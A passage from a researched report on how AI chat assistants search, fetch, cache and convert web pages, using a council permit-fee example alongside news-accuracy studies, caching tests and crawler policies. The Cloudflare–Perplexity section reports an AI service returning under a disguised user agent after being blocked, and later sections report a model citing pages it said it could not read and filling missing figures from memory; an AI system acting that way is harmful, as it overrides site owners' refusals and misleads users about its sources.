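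Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* that by October, government health sites, research sites and regulators had risen among ChatGPT's most-cited US sources, while explainer sites had fallen. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that citations had fallen by up to 90% for major publishers whose Google rankings had stayed stable. Because ChatGPT's choice of sources changes, any percentage describing it, including RESONEO's, needs a date.

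### Six chatbots and 2,100 news questions

These captures don't measure whether the answers were right. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this for news in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a study led from Stanford. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected the top articles from six regional BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each day a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turned the articles into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, written in the language of the article and with five options each. Over the 14 days, that made 2,100 questions about details such as a figure, a name or a place. Six chatbots answered all of them using their own search tools, mostly within a day of publication.

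| System | All questions | Hindi questions | Questions with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 90.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 86.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 88.0% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 82.0% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 75.4% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 54.6% | not tested | not tested |

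The overall scores are high for events only hours old, but the answer options made the questions easier. On 6 April the researchers gave the models a day's questions with and without options. Across 850 pairs, accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell the most, by about 22 points, and Gemini 3 Pro's the least, by about 11. The systems stayed in the same order, so their ranking is more reliable than their scores. Real users don't supply options and may phrase questions loosely, so they would probably see accuracy nearer the lower figures.

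Suzgun and colleagues used the providers' developer interfaces, from servers in the United States. They describe these as the production systems that people use, but RESONEO's comparison suggests that GPT-5's 85% may not hold for the ChatGPT app. The gap of less than a point between the top two systems means little, because Gemini 3 Flash was answering questions it had written.

Search accounted for much of the models' accuracy. Without it, they answered between 51% and 61% of the US & Canada questions correctly, far above the 20% expected from guessing. They often had background information on a story, and the answer options helped. Search added 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4, whose errors fell from 12.2 a day to 0.8.

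#### Two ways to miss the right page

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers into eight classes. The largest (38.8%) is what Suzgun and colleagues call retrieval failure, in which the search returned nothing sufficiently relevant. The second largest (32.7%) is source divergence, in which the chatbot found a page on the right topic that gave different details. Both are retrieval failures in a broader sense, because the assistant searched but never obtained a page containing the expected answer.

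The BBC Hindi article said that 7% of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, but GPT-5 answered 10%, citing another site. Sometimes a model found several figures and chose badly. Asked about US tariff revenue in the previous year, which the BBC put at $240 billion, Gemini 3 Pro found estimates of $240 billion, $264 billion, $287 billion and $320 billion. It chose $320 billion because the wording of that report seemed to fit the question best.

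The other six classes make up 28.5% of the errors. In 9.2% the model had the right information but gave its answer in an unusable form, and in 8.2% it overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or prior beliefs. It misread the right source in only 3.3%. In the rest, it attached a fact to the wrong person or place, confused dates, or left out a qualifier such as "proposed".

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that finding the right source is the main difficulty. Kale's failure analysis also attributes most errors to queries and sources, and few to misreading the results. But the news study does not distinguish a poor query from a poor index or a poor choice among results, so better search engines alone might not fix the problem. The classification is also rough, since all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors and the researchers have not yet checked a sample by hand.

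The scoring probably inflates the second class too. The BBC said *Dawson's Creek* had averaged "about six million viewers". Grok 4 calculated 4.95 million from the figures for each season, chose five million and was marked wrong. A chatbot that found a better source than the article would also be marked wrong. The researchers acknowledge this problem and corrected four faulty answer keys, but left several debatable questions in place.

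#### The Hindi gap

All six systems did worst in Hindi, with an average accuracy of 79.3%, against 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five services. The models write fluent Hindi, and without search they did about as well on the Hindi questions as on the English ones. But search helped less in Hindi, adding only 15 points for GPT-5. This suggests that the problem is the search, not the models' grasp of the language.

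Suzgun and colleagues think Hindi questions often lead to English pages, which report different details. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for these questions, ahead of every Hindi news outlet, but it made up only 3.1% of citations. The researchers suggest other possible causes, including poor indexing of pages in the Devanagari script and the way models phrase their queries. The American servers may also have tilted results towards English. BBC Hindi also publishes more local, transport and education stories, which the models handled worse in every language. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the study can't show how much each of the other causes contributed.

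The choice of the BBC also affects the results. Search engines index it thoroughly, so less prominent outlets would probably produce lower scores. But the BBC also restricts crawlers, and some providers may respect those restrictions more than others. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers. Claude never did, but still got 90.4% right by finding the same facts elsewhere. The researchers didn't compare the systems with human readers, and two weeks of results can't show how later versions would perform.

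#### Questions with a false premise

People often get a detail wrong when they ask about the news. To test the effect, Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions from the US & Canada set and added a sixth option, such as "Insufficient information to answer". In one question, they wrote that Jesse Jackson Jr. had died at 84 and asked for his birth name. The man who had died was his father, the civil-rights leader. GPT-5 accepted the premise, cited a Wikipedia article about the son and chose a name.

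The four systems in this test scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but between 19% and 70% on questions altered to include a false premise. GPT-5 scored lowest, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and accepted the false premise in 64% of cases. Searching does not necessarily prevent this, because the model may include the user's mistake in its query and then look for pages that fit.

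Claude detected 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly, because it sometimes failed to find the true facts or chose the wrong option anyway. Grok 4 detected fewer, 59%, but often found the right information without commenting on the error. Claude's behaviour may still be more helpful to users, since a warning that the question contains a mistake is useful even when the answer is wrong. The researchers treat the results as suggestive because the test was small, in English only, and used mistakes written for the test, which may differ from those people actually make.

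## Fetching the page: live visits, stored copies and refusals

When the search snippets don't answer a question, the model can request the page. It may receive the live page, a copy saved weeks earlier, an error code or the text of a login form. The result depends on the provider's software and the site's server, and the model often has little information for telling which one it received.

### From address to text

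A fetch tool first checks the address. Anthropic's rejects addresses that are new to the conversation, longer than 250 characters or on a domain that the developer has excluded. Google's equivalent, URL context, lets Gemini read pages whose addresses are in the prompt. According to Google Cloud's *URL context*, the tool runs a content moderation check on each address and takes up to 20 per request. In March 2026, the independent tester rhyannonjoy sent 21 addresses, and Google's interface refused the whole request without retrieving any (*Key Findings for Gemini’s URL Context Tool, Raw*).

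Many sites have a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that particular automated visitors may read. The file can't block visitors, so it works only if operators build their programs to read and obey it.

The software then sends the site's server a request that includes a user agent, a line of text identifying the visiting program. A person's browser sends its own name and version, while a visit on behalf of a ChatGPT user includes the name ChatGPT-User/1.0. Any program can send any name, so OpenAI also publishes the network addresses its bots use, and a site can check a visitor's address against that list.

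The server replies with a status code, such as 200 for success, 404 for a missing page, 403 for a refusal or 429 for too many requests. Most codes in the 300s are redirects, which send the visitor to another address. After a council reorganises its website, the old address of the permit page might redirect to the home page. The fetch would then succeed, but the text would not include the permit fee.

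File type and size also limit what the tools can read. Anthropic's tool reads only text and PDFs, and it cuts a document off at any length limit the developer has set. Google's tool also reads images and accepts up to 34 MB from one address, according to *URL context*, the Firebase version of the instructions, written for Google's app-development platform. The tool doesn't always follow Google's lists of supported types. In rhyannonjoy's runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it reported success on a YouTube video, which Google lists as unsupported, and failed every time on a valid public PDF, although PDFs are supported. An address that returned structured data worked in the first two runs and failed in the last two, by which time the tester had moved from the free tier to the paid one. One PDF is weak evidence, and rhyannonjoy recommends trying others. In the parking permit example, the same failure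 would keep the assistant from reading the rule on leased cars.

When Anthropic's fetch tool fails to retrieve a page, the developer's program still receives status 200, because the request to Claude succeeded and only a tool inside it failed. The response body contains the error as one of eight codes, so a developer who counts only failed requests will miss every failed fetch. One of these codes, url_not_accessible, covers HTTP errors in general, so a deleted page and a page that blocks bots can look identical to both the developer and the model.

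### Live visits and stored copies

Providers keep copies partly because visiting sites is slow. Peec's *ChatGPT caches pages instead of fetching them live* (2026) cites bulk measurements by the HTTP Archive, in which 58% of pages take longer than 0.8 seconds to load. Providers differ in when they use a stored copy instead of visiting the site.

| Tool | Where the page comes from | If that source lacks the page |
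|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, web fetch | The site, or a cache that Anthropic manages automatically | The model receives an error code |
| Google, URL context | Google's index | The tool visits the site |
| OpenAI, web search (default) | Stored copies or a live visit | The model may fail to open the page |
| OpenAI, web search (cache-only) | OpenAI's index and cache | ChatGPT may report that it can't open the page |
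| Amazon, Web Search | Amazon's index and cache | The model tells the user or answers from what it has |

Google's instructions conflict on whether its tool fetches live versions of pages. Google Cloud says it does, while Firebase lists as a limitation that it does not. Both describe the same procedure, in which the tool looks in Google's index first and visits the site only if the index lacks the page. A well-known page will therefore normally come from the index, while one published an hour ago may well be fetched live. Neither gives a maximum age for an indexed copy, though Google Cloud warns that some of the information may be stale.

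According to OpenAI's *Web search*, live access is on by default, and developers can turn it off with the external_web_access setting. Amazon's tool, which serves OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud platform, has the same setting with the same default. However, AWS's *Web Search* explains that Amazon's standard permissions don't include external access, so a request with the default setting triggers an "access denied" error. The model then answers from Amazon's stored pages, and its answer includes a statement that it could not reach the outside web. Even with the permission, Amazon currently serves every page from its own store.

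Some organisations use a version of ChatGPT that relies only on stored content. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* makes no promise about how often a given page is refreshed, and warns that results may not include the date of the copy. It advises against using this mode to establish what a page said at a particular time. Pages can be missing because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login or depends on scripts, or because the page is new or rarely visited. For example, a PDF deep inside a small council's website is likely to be missing.

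### How ChatGPT's copies age

Even in ordinary ChatGPT, which can access live pages, the model may read an old copy. The copy comes from a store of whole pages that RESONEO calls the read cache, to distinguish it from the index that supplies snippets. To find out when ChatGPT had made a copy, the researchers built test pages that showed a new random code at every visit, and the server logged each code. If ChatGPT later repeated a code, the log showed which visit had produced its copy.

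One account asked ChatGPT for a page that nobody had read before, and the server logged a single visit from ChatGPT-User. Twenty-two minutes later, an unconnected account in another country asked for the same page. ChatGPT gave this account the same code as the first, and the server logged no second visit. Users therefore share the cache, whatever their country or subscription.

RESONEO then varied the interval. ChatGPT did not revisit the page after 3, 16 or 25 minutes, but it did after 31 and 33 minutes, an hour, nine hours and ten days. The limit therefore lies between 25 and 31 minutes, and RESONEO considers 30 plausible. Once a copy is older than that, ChatGPT still passes it to the model, then visits the site in the background and stores the new version for the next person who asks. Web engineers call this stale-while-revalidate. It keeps answers fast, and pages that people ask about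 often stay nearly current, but if nobody has asked about a page for months, the next person may get a copy that is months old.

ChatGPT was still using a stored copy of RESONEO's test page after 12 days. Jérôme Salomon of Oncrawl, a search-marketing software company, found ChatGPT using pages 91 days after the last visit by an OpenAI bot. RESONEO did not reproduce that result, but Salomon's server log firmly establishes the date of the last visit. Neither saw a copy expire. The cache also kept RESONEO's test pages despite a "no-store" header, which forbids storage, and some of Salomon's pages despite a "noindex" tag, which asks search engines to leave a page out of their results.

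OAI-SearchBot, the bot that builds OpenAI's index, updates the snippets, while visits from ChatGPT-User refresh only the whole-page copy. A page can therefore have a recent copy in the cache and an old snippet in the search results. 13% of the snippets were more than a month behind OpenAI's latest crawl. Some large sites were further behind. Of 308 Wikipedia results that RESONEO obtained through the developer interface, 209 were between 8 and 90 days old. Copies of Reddit threads typically dated from the day the threads started, so they lacked most later replies. ChatGPT's configuration also describes a cache of finished answers, valid for 24 hours. If a new question is close enough to an earlier one, ChatGPT can reuse the answer without searching or fetching.

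Peec reached a similar conclusion by testing ChatGPT's lockdown mode, which cannot browse live pages. ChatGPT still returned the latest home pages of three search-marketing publications when asked for them. The test confirms that stored copies exist, which OpenAI documents for that mode, but does not show how often ordinary answers use them. RESONEO's codes are better evidence of that, although the half-hour figure rests on two test pages and OpenAI can change it at any time.

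#### Last year's fee

These rules alone can produce a wrong answer to the permit question. Suppose the council's page gives the fee in plain text, without a script, and nobody has asked ChatGPT about it before 20 March 2026.

| Date and time | Event | Copy the model reads | Fee in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March | A resident asks, and ChatGPT visits the page | 20 March | £60, correct |
| 1 April | The council changes the page to £84 | | |
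| 10 June, 10:00 | A second resident asks | 20 March | £60, wrong |
| 10 June, 10:01 | ChatGPT visits in the background and stores the new page | | |
| 10 June, 10:15 | A neighbour asks | 10 June | £84, correct |

The second resident gets last year's fee with a link to the council's page. Anyone who follows the link sees £84 and may conclude that the model misread the page, although it correctly reported the text it received. The council's web team could be misled too, because its log shows a visit from ChatGPT-User at about the time of the question. That visit fetched the current fee for the neighbour.

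With Google's tool, the same error could last until Google next crawled the page, because the tool looks for a copy in Google's index before visiting the page live. Anthropic's tool returns a retrieval time, which could help a developer spot an old copy, but the instructions don't specify whether, for a cached page, this is the time of the original visit.

### What survives the conversion

ChatGPT stores its copies as Markdown, plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and links. RESONEO found that the conversion removes scripts, embedded frames and JSON-LD, a block of structured data in which many sites list prices, dates and opening hours for search engines. The stored copy would therefore omit a fee that appeared only in that block. The conversion keeps the descriptions attached to images. When ChatGPT opens a page on request, the text also includes the menu and footer.

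Converting a page to Markdown also keeps text that the page's styling hides from visitors. For example, a council might leave last year's charges in a collapsed panel below the current ones, where few residents would notice them. The model would read both sets, and in Markdown they could look equally current.

ChatGPT's fetch tool, like Anthropic's, does not run scripts. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT's tool also rejects pages larger than 4 MB, with status code 400. With Anthropic's tool, the model would still read the beginning of an overlong document. RESONEO notes that very few web pages reach 4 MB.

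### Which bots obey robots.txt

A site can turn away an assistant that has no account or subscription, makes too many requests (rate limiting) or looks automated (bot protection). Some paywalled sites send the opening paragraphs with a normal success code, so the fetch looks successful. OpenAI tells advertisers whose pages its crawlers can't read to check robots.txt first, then protection services such as Cloudflare and Akamai.

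Each large provider uses separate bots for separate jobs, so a site can block one and allow another. Blocking OpenAI's training bot, GPTBot, keeps a site's content out of future training but not out of ChatGPT's search answers. Blocking OAI-SearchBot removes it from those answers, except as a plain link. The companies disagree most about visits triggered by a user's question.

| Company | Bot that builds the search index | Bot that visits for a user | Does the visit for a user obey robots.txt? |
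|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| OpenAI | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Rules "may not apply" |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Generally not |
| Google | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-NotebookLM | Generally not |

Anthropic adds that its bots don't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors. The Perplexity entry follows the comparison in Search Engine Journal, and the Google entry comes from Google's list of programs that fetch pages at a user's request. OpenAI's documentation once said that robots.txt rules applied to all three of its bots. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that the company removed ChatGPT-User from that statement.

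OpenAI and Google both justify the exemption by saying that a person asked for the page. On this view the fetch resembles a browser visit, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. Publishers can reply that a browser shows the person the page and its advertising, while an assistant usually doesn't. RESONEO's results weaken the comparison further, because a browser fetches a page for one reader, while a copy fetched by ChatGPT-User can be supplied to other people for months.

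### Cloudflare's blocks and payments

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can block them. On 1 July 2025 it moved to block AI crawlers by default and let site owners charge them for access, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025).

A year later, Lee and Becker of Cloudflare announced in *Your site, your rules* that the company was classifying AI bots by purpose. Search bots build an index, Training bots collect material for models, and Agent bots, such as ChatGPT-User, act for a user, often one who is waiting for an answer. From 15 September 2026, new domains would by default block Training and Agent bots, but not Search bots, on pages with advertisements. Customers with free accounts would move to the same defaults unless they opted out, according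 to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement signals that the owner wants a person to see the page. Cloudflare also planned to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, as Constantin reported in *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026).

Cloudflare dropped the part of the plan that would have blocked Googlebot on sites that refused AI training. Googlebot gathers pages for both search and training, so those sites would have risked disappearing from Google. The replacement, a setting called Disallow AI Training, lets crawlers that do both keep indexing pages for search (Southern, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, 2026). The setting relies on the crawlers' operators to respect it. Google and Apple already do, and Bing plans to from early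 2027.

In the permit example, if both sites used Cloudflare's new defaults for Agent bots, the assistant could probably open the council's page with the current fee but not the local newspaper's outdated article, because council pages seldom have advertisements and the newspaper's page probably has some. The £60 could still appear in a search snippet, because the defaults allow Search bots on both sites.

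#### The dispute with Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its visits to websites. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes complaints from customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots but still found their content in its answers. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots at network level. When asked about the domains, Perplexity still gave detailed information about their content.

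Corral and colleagues report that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived from changing network addresses outside Perplexity's published range, with a user agent that imitated Google Chrome on a Mac. They counted 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot, and removed Perplexity from Cloudflare's list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. When the researchers removed the robots.txt rule and showed it a block page instead, it stopped again. OpenAI has since loosened its commitment to follow robots.txt, so ChatGPT-User may no longer stop when only robots.txt blocks it.

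Perplexity replied that its visits answer users' questions and that Cloudflare can't tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper, as quoted in iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. It also disputed the count of 3 to 6 million daily requests, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. It said those requests came from BrowserBase, a service that runs web browsers for many companies' AI agents, and that its own use of BrowserBase was fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

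If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare greatly overstated the scale. But that doesn't explain why Perplexity's answers included content from the test domains, which its declared bots had no permitted way to reach. Perplexity's argument that it was acting for users justifies ignoring robots.txt, since somebody had asked about those sites, but it doesn't justify returning under a different name after a network block. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells the blocking service.

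### How many sites refuse

Published counts come close to measuring how often sites refuse AI assistants, but they don't measure it exactly. As of September 2026, 17% of Cloudflare's sites blocked AI training and under 1% refused search crawlers, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. In a sample of 668,523 sites from the same month, about 13% had robots.txt rules for named AI crawlers, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Popular sites seem to use such rules more. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, found rules for GPTBot on almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites.

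None of these figures measures the share of sites that would refuse ChatGPT-User or Claude-User when someone asks a question. A rule that names a crawler may allow it, and many of the rules concern training. The figures also leave out bot protection, which can block a visitor that robots.txt allows. The low share of sites that refuse search crawlers suggests that most owners who block AI bots still want people to find their pages, but a site that allows an indexing bot may still refuse a live fetch.

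### When the fetch fails

After a failed fetch, the assistant can tell the user, look for another source, or answer from search snippets and what the model learned in training, and providers' instructions describe all three. OpenAI's guide to offline search says ChatGPT may report that it can't access a page or ask the user to paste the text. Amazon's guide says that when a page is missing from the cache, the assistant may tell the user or answer from the best information available. It also says that when search results don't support an answer, the model will admit this and not fill the gap from training. The two statements are compatible only if the "best information" comes from other search results.

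When Cloudflare succeeded in blocking Perplexity, the service used other websites instead, and its answers became less specific. Perplexity acknowledges that it may still index the domain, headline and a short factual summary of a page that robots.txt bars it from crawling, so an answer can draw on that summary without fetching the page.

RESONEO made ten requests for content from the news agency Reuters through OpenAI's developer interface. None returned any sources, and the answers openly stated that the site couldn't be reached. The model had run 47 searches restricted to Reuters, all of which came back empty. In the ChatGPT app, however, Reuters appeared more often than any other news site, with 120 results. RESONEO attributes this to a direct channel through which publishers send articles to OpenAI without a crawl. A developer who tested only the interface would wrongly conclude that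 ChatGPT has no access to Reuters.

Another source is more likely to work when many sites have the same fact. Claude did well in the BBC news test without citing the BBC because other outlets had covered the same events. But only the council is sure to update a permit fee. If an assistant can't fetch the council's page and turns to the most prominent alternative, the 2025 article with the £60 fee, it will give a wrong answer with a genuine source.

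The evidence on these choices comes from providers' descriptions and small tests, and no study cited here counts how often each assistant says that a fetch failed. In the permit case, telling the resident about the failure matters more than which second source the assistant uses. A resident who is told that the council's page didn't open and that a 2025 article gave the fee as £60 knows to check with the council, but one who gets only the figure and the newspaper link can't tell that the assistant tried the council's page.

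## Turning a page into text: scripts, tables, menus and PDFs

After a successful fetch, the assistant's software has the page as HTML, the code a browser uses to draw what a visitor sees. A model could read this code directly, but little of it is content. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) found in *HtmlRAG* that real web pages average over 80,000 tokens, more than 90% of them styling, scripts, comments and other material with no meaning for a reader. The software therefore converts the code into text before the model reads it. Mistakes in this conversion are easy to miss because the fetch has succeeded and the model has something to read.

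### From code to text

HTML labels pieces of text with tags. `<h1>` marks a main heading, `<p>` a paragraph and `<td>` a table cell. Tags can contain other tags, so software can treat a page as a tree: the body of the page branches into a menu, a main part and a footer, and the main part branches into headings and paragraphs. Programmers call this tree the document object model, or DOM. A shortened version of Harnwick's permit page might look like this:

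```html
<body>
  <nav><a href="/">Home</a> <a href="/bins">Bins</a> <a href="/tax">Council tax</a></nav>
  <main>
    <h1>Resident parking permits</h1>
    <p>Each household can have two permits.</p>
    <p>Annual fee for a second permit: <span id="fee"></span></p>
    <script src="/fees.js"></script>
  </main>
  <footer>Harnwick Council, Market Square</footer>
</body>
```

A typical converter first deletes scripts and styling. It then looks for the main content, either by dropping branches with obvious tags such as `<nav>` and `<footer>` or by measuring each branch. Long text with few links is probably content, while short phrases that are nearly all links are probably a menu. The older extraction tool jusText works this way, according to *PACE* (2026). Finally, the converter writes out what is left as plain text or Markdown:

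```
# Resident parking permits

Each household can have two permits.

Annual fee for a second permit:
```

In a browser, the script fees.js fetches the current charge from the council's server and puts "£84" into the empty `<span>`. The converter deleted the script without running it, so the line ends at the colon.

### Content that scripts load

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested whether the fetch tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI can read text that scripts deliver. Each test page contained five secret codes. One was always in ordinary HTML, to prove that the page had reached the model, and the researchers varied where they put the other four.

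| Where the other four codes were | Visible in a browser | Returned by the three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary HTML text | Yes | Yes |
| Scrambled, in a script on the page | Yes | No |
| Scrambled, in a separate script file | Yes | No |
| In a data block that a script copies onto the page | Yes | No |
| In a JSON-LD block | No | No |

None of the tools requested the separate script file. In the last two versions, the tools missed the codes even though they were readable in the page's source without running any scripts. Chen and colleagues infer that the converters delete everything inside script tags, which fits RESONEO's finding that ChatGPT's stored copies lack JSON-LD. About 40% of the popular homepages they checked contain JSON-LD, though some of it probably repeats text found elsewhere on the page.

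Search Engine World's *Do AI Assistants Actually Render Your JavaScript when Grounding?* describes a test of 12 consumer assistants. Each was given the address of its own secret page and asked to summarise it and report a reference number. The page's HTML contained a false number, which a script replaced with the real one. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Meta AI, Microsoft Copilot and Grok all reported the false number. DeepSeek, ERNIE, Qwen, Kimi and Mistral reported the real one, and the server's log showed that they had run the script. Grok also ran it in one of its many requests but still reported the false number.

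The test used one prompt per assistant, so it can't show how consistently each behaves, but the log is strong evidence that those five can run scripts. Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that no service reads content that appears only through JavaScript, but their script test covered only three providers, none of them among the five.

Vercel's *The rise of the AI crawler* found in 2024 that no major AI crawler ran scripts except Google's, because Gemini could use the infrastructure of Google's search crawler. Gemini's failure seems to contradict this, but both results may be right. The secret page was new and nothing linked to it, so Google's index can't have contained it and Gemini had to fetch it live. For an established page, Gemini may get text that Google's crawler rendered earlier.

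An assistant that doesn't run scripts can report an outdated figure even when it has just visited the right page. For example, a council might leave last year's £60 in the HTML as a placeholder and have a script replace it with £84, in which case the assistant would report £60.

Coding assistants have the same limitation, which affects them often because many documentation sites rely on scripts. Of the nine coding agents in *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026), only Aider and OpenCode fetched pages with a full browser. Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Platform Comparisons*, by rhyannonjoy, estimates that Windsurf receives about 20–35% of the expected amount of text from pages built by scripts, and that little or none of it is prose.

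### Tabs, accordions and endless scrolling

Some websites with tabs or accordions (panels that open on a click) send all the text at once and hide the closed panels. The text then reaches the model, but perhaps without its labels. If the permit page had tabs for residents, visitors and businesses, the model could receive three fees in a row with nothing to show which fee applied to which group.

Other sites load a panel's text only when someone clicks on it, so the text never reaches the converter. rhyannonjoy had Claude fetch a tutorial with tabs for Python, Java and four other options. According to Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the tool returned only the title, a preview notice and the placeholder for a drop-down menu. Even software that runs the page's scripts may have to click each tab to get its text.

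With endless scrolling, a site sends the first few items of a list and loads more as the visitor approaches the bottom. Text converted before the rest loads is missing the later items but looks like a complete list. If Harnwick listed its permit zones this way, an assistant might tell a resident that their street has no permit scheme because the street was in the third batch, which never loaded. *The Silent Spill* (2026), which searched public web addresses for leaked personal data, dealt with this by loading each page in a browser window as tall as the whole page and waiting five seconds. On 10,000 random addresses, waiting ten seconds instead of five revealed less than 2% more leaks. This method can still miss items on pages that load a new batch after every scroll.

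### Menus that crowd out the content

A converter that keeps too much can bury the content under menus, footers and lists of related pages. In rhyannonjoy's tests, Claude's fetch tool removed the styling code from a short documentation page but kept the navigation. Claude estimated that the first 60–65% of the characters were navigation and that the documentation followed intact. When rhyannonjoy limited the long tutorial to about 5,000 tokens, the navigation filled the whole allowance and the text stopped in the middle of a link.

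The site also offered the short page in Markdown. Claude estimated this version at 4,900–5,600 characters, 60–65% shorter than the HTML version at 13,700–14,200.

Claude estimated all of these sizes and percentages itself. A script counted 25,925 characters in the HTML version, nearly twice Claude's figure. If Claude's estimate for the Markdown version was accurate, the real reduction was closer to 80%. If Claude underestimated both versions by the same proportion, the reduction was about what it reported. The tests therefore show that navigation took up much of the text, but not how much.

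### Tables that come apart

Suppose Harnwick also publishes a table of charges:

| Permit | 2025–26 | 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|
| First | £30 | £42 |
| Second | £60 | £84 |
| Visitor book | | £15 |

A converter that keeps only the text in the cells turns a table of permit fees into "Permit 2025–26 2026–27 First £30 £42 Second £60 £84 Visitor book £15". The council introduced visitor books in 2026, so their 2025–26 cell was empty and the converter dropped it. The £15 comes directly after the label, where the other rows have the 2025–26 fee, and the model has to infer which year it belongs to. Markdown preserves simple tables like this one, but its standard table format can't show a heading that spans several columns.

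Tan and colleagues argue that models should read cleaned-up HTML, which preserves the page's structure. They took 400 questions from each of six public question sets, ran a Bing search for each question and gave the pages to the model Llama 3.1 70B in four formats. Their cleaning rules removed styling, scripts and redundant tags, which cut the number of tokens by 94%. Converting the pages to plain text cut it by 97%, and converting them to Markdown cut it by 90%.

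On the five sets with short answers, cleaned HTML did best on three and plain text on two. The gap between them was never more than two percentage points, or eight questions out of 400. Plain text beat Markdown slightly on all five sets, and beat raw HTML by 5.5 to 16 points. These results strongly support cleaning pages but give little evidence about which clean format is best. Most of the questions were about general facts, and a test of questions about tables might show a larger advantage for HTML.

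### Text in images and PDFs

If the council publishes its charges as a picture of a poster, the HTML contains only the picture's address and perhaps a short description. A converter can keep the description, but recovering the text in the picture takes optical character recognition (OCR), software that identifies letters in images. OCR is too slow to run on everything, so *Silent Spill* used it mainly on pages with very little readable text.

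PDFs are difficult for a different reason. A PDF records where to draw each piece of text on the page, but often not which pieces belong to the same paragraph, column or table. Extraction software has to work this out from the positions. If it reads straight across a page with two columns, the rule about leased cars might come out like this:

```
Leased cars need a letter    Refunds take 28 days
from the leasing company.    from the date of return.
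```

Without the gap in the middle, the first line would read "Leased cars need a letter Refunds take 28 days". A scanned PDF is harder to read because each page is a picture, with no text unless someone has already run OCR on it. An assistant could open such a PDF and find no mention of leased cars.

Anthropic states that its fetch tool extracts text from PDFs automatically. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all returned every code from a PDF. But the test PDFs contained only plain lines of text in a standard font, which is about as easy as PDF text extraction gets.

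*CLEAR* (2026), which converts scientific papers from PDF to Markdown, compared the two formats on questions about the papers' figures. With the model and setting kept the same, Markdown gave better results in four of six comparisons, and one model gained 12.3 points. But two questions got wrong answers only with the Markdown, because the model that described the figures had written down a wrong value for a chart without labels. A model that answers from the Markdown alone can't detect such an error, because the description has replaced the chart.

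### An empty page with a success code

Some pages arrive with a success code but hold only a consent notice, a login form, an error message or an empty shell for scripts to fill. A consent notice can look like the main content because it consists of full sentences with few links. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) compared what sites send to browsers and to AI agents. A language model flagged 177 sites for a closer look, and most of the flagged text was block notices and sign-in prompts.

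An empty shell does more damage than an error because it gives the model less reason to try another source or tell the user that the page didn't open. The model receives a title, a heading and the words "Annual fee for a second permit:" from the right address. It may fill the gap with the £60 from a search snippet or a figure from memory, then link to the council's page. The developer can't easily catch this either. Anthropic's tool reports a failed fetch with an error code, but it returns a shell as an ordinary document with a title and a retrieval time.

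Models sometimes detect that part of a page is missing. In rhyannonjoy's test, Claude correctly identified the missing tabs and explained that they needed JavaScript. But the prompt had asked it to describe what it received, and a model asked to find a fee may be less likely to detect missing content.

A link under an answer is weak evidence that the assistant read the page. When Chen and colleagues asked about 90 public homepages, xAI's model cited the page in nearly every answer, but 46% of its answers included a statement that it could not read the page. If a stored copy contains only the page's shell, other users could also be affected, because Anthropic and xAI can reuse a copy for a day or more.

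Developers can reduce the problem by treating a fetch as failed when the converted text is suspiciously short. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) scores extraction tools on the same principle. For the 23 test pages that depend on scripts, a tool gets full marks for returning nothing and zero for returning the menu.

### Running the page in a browser

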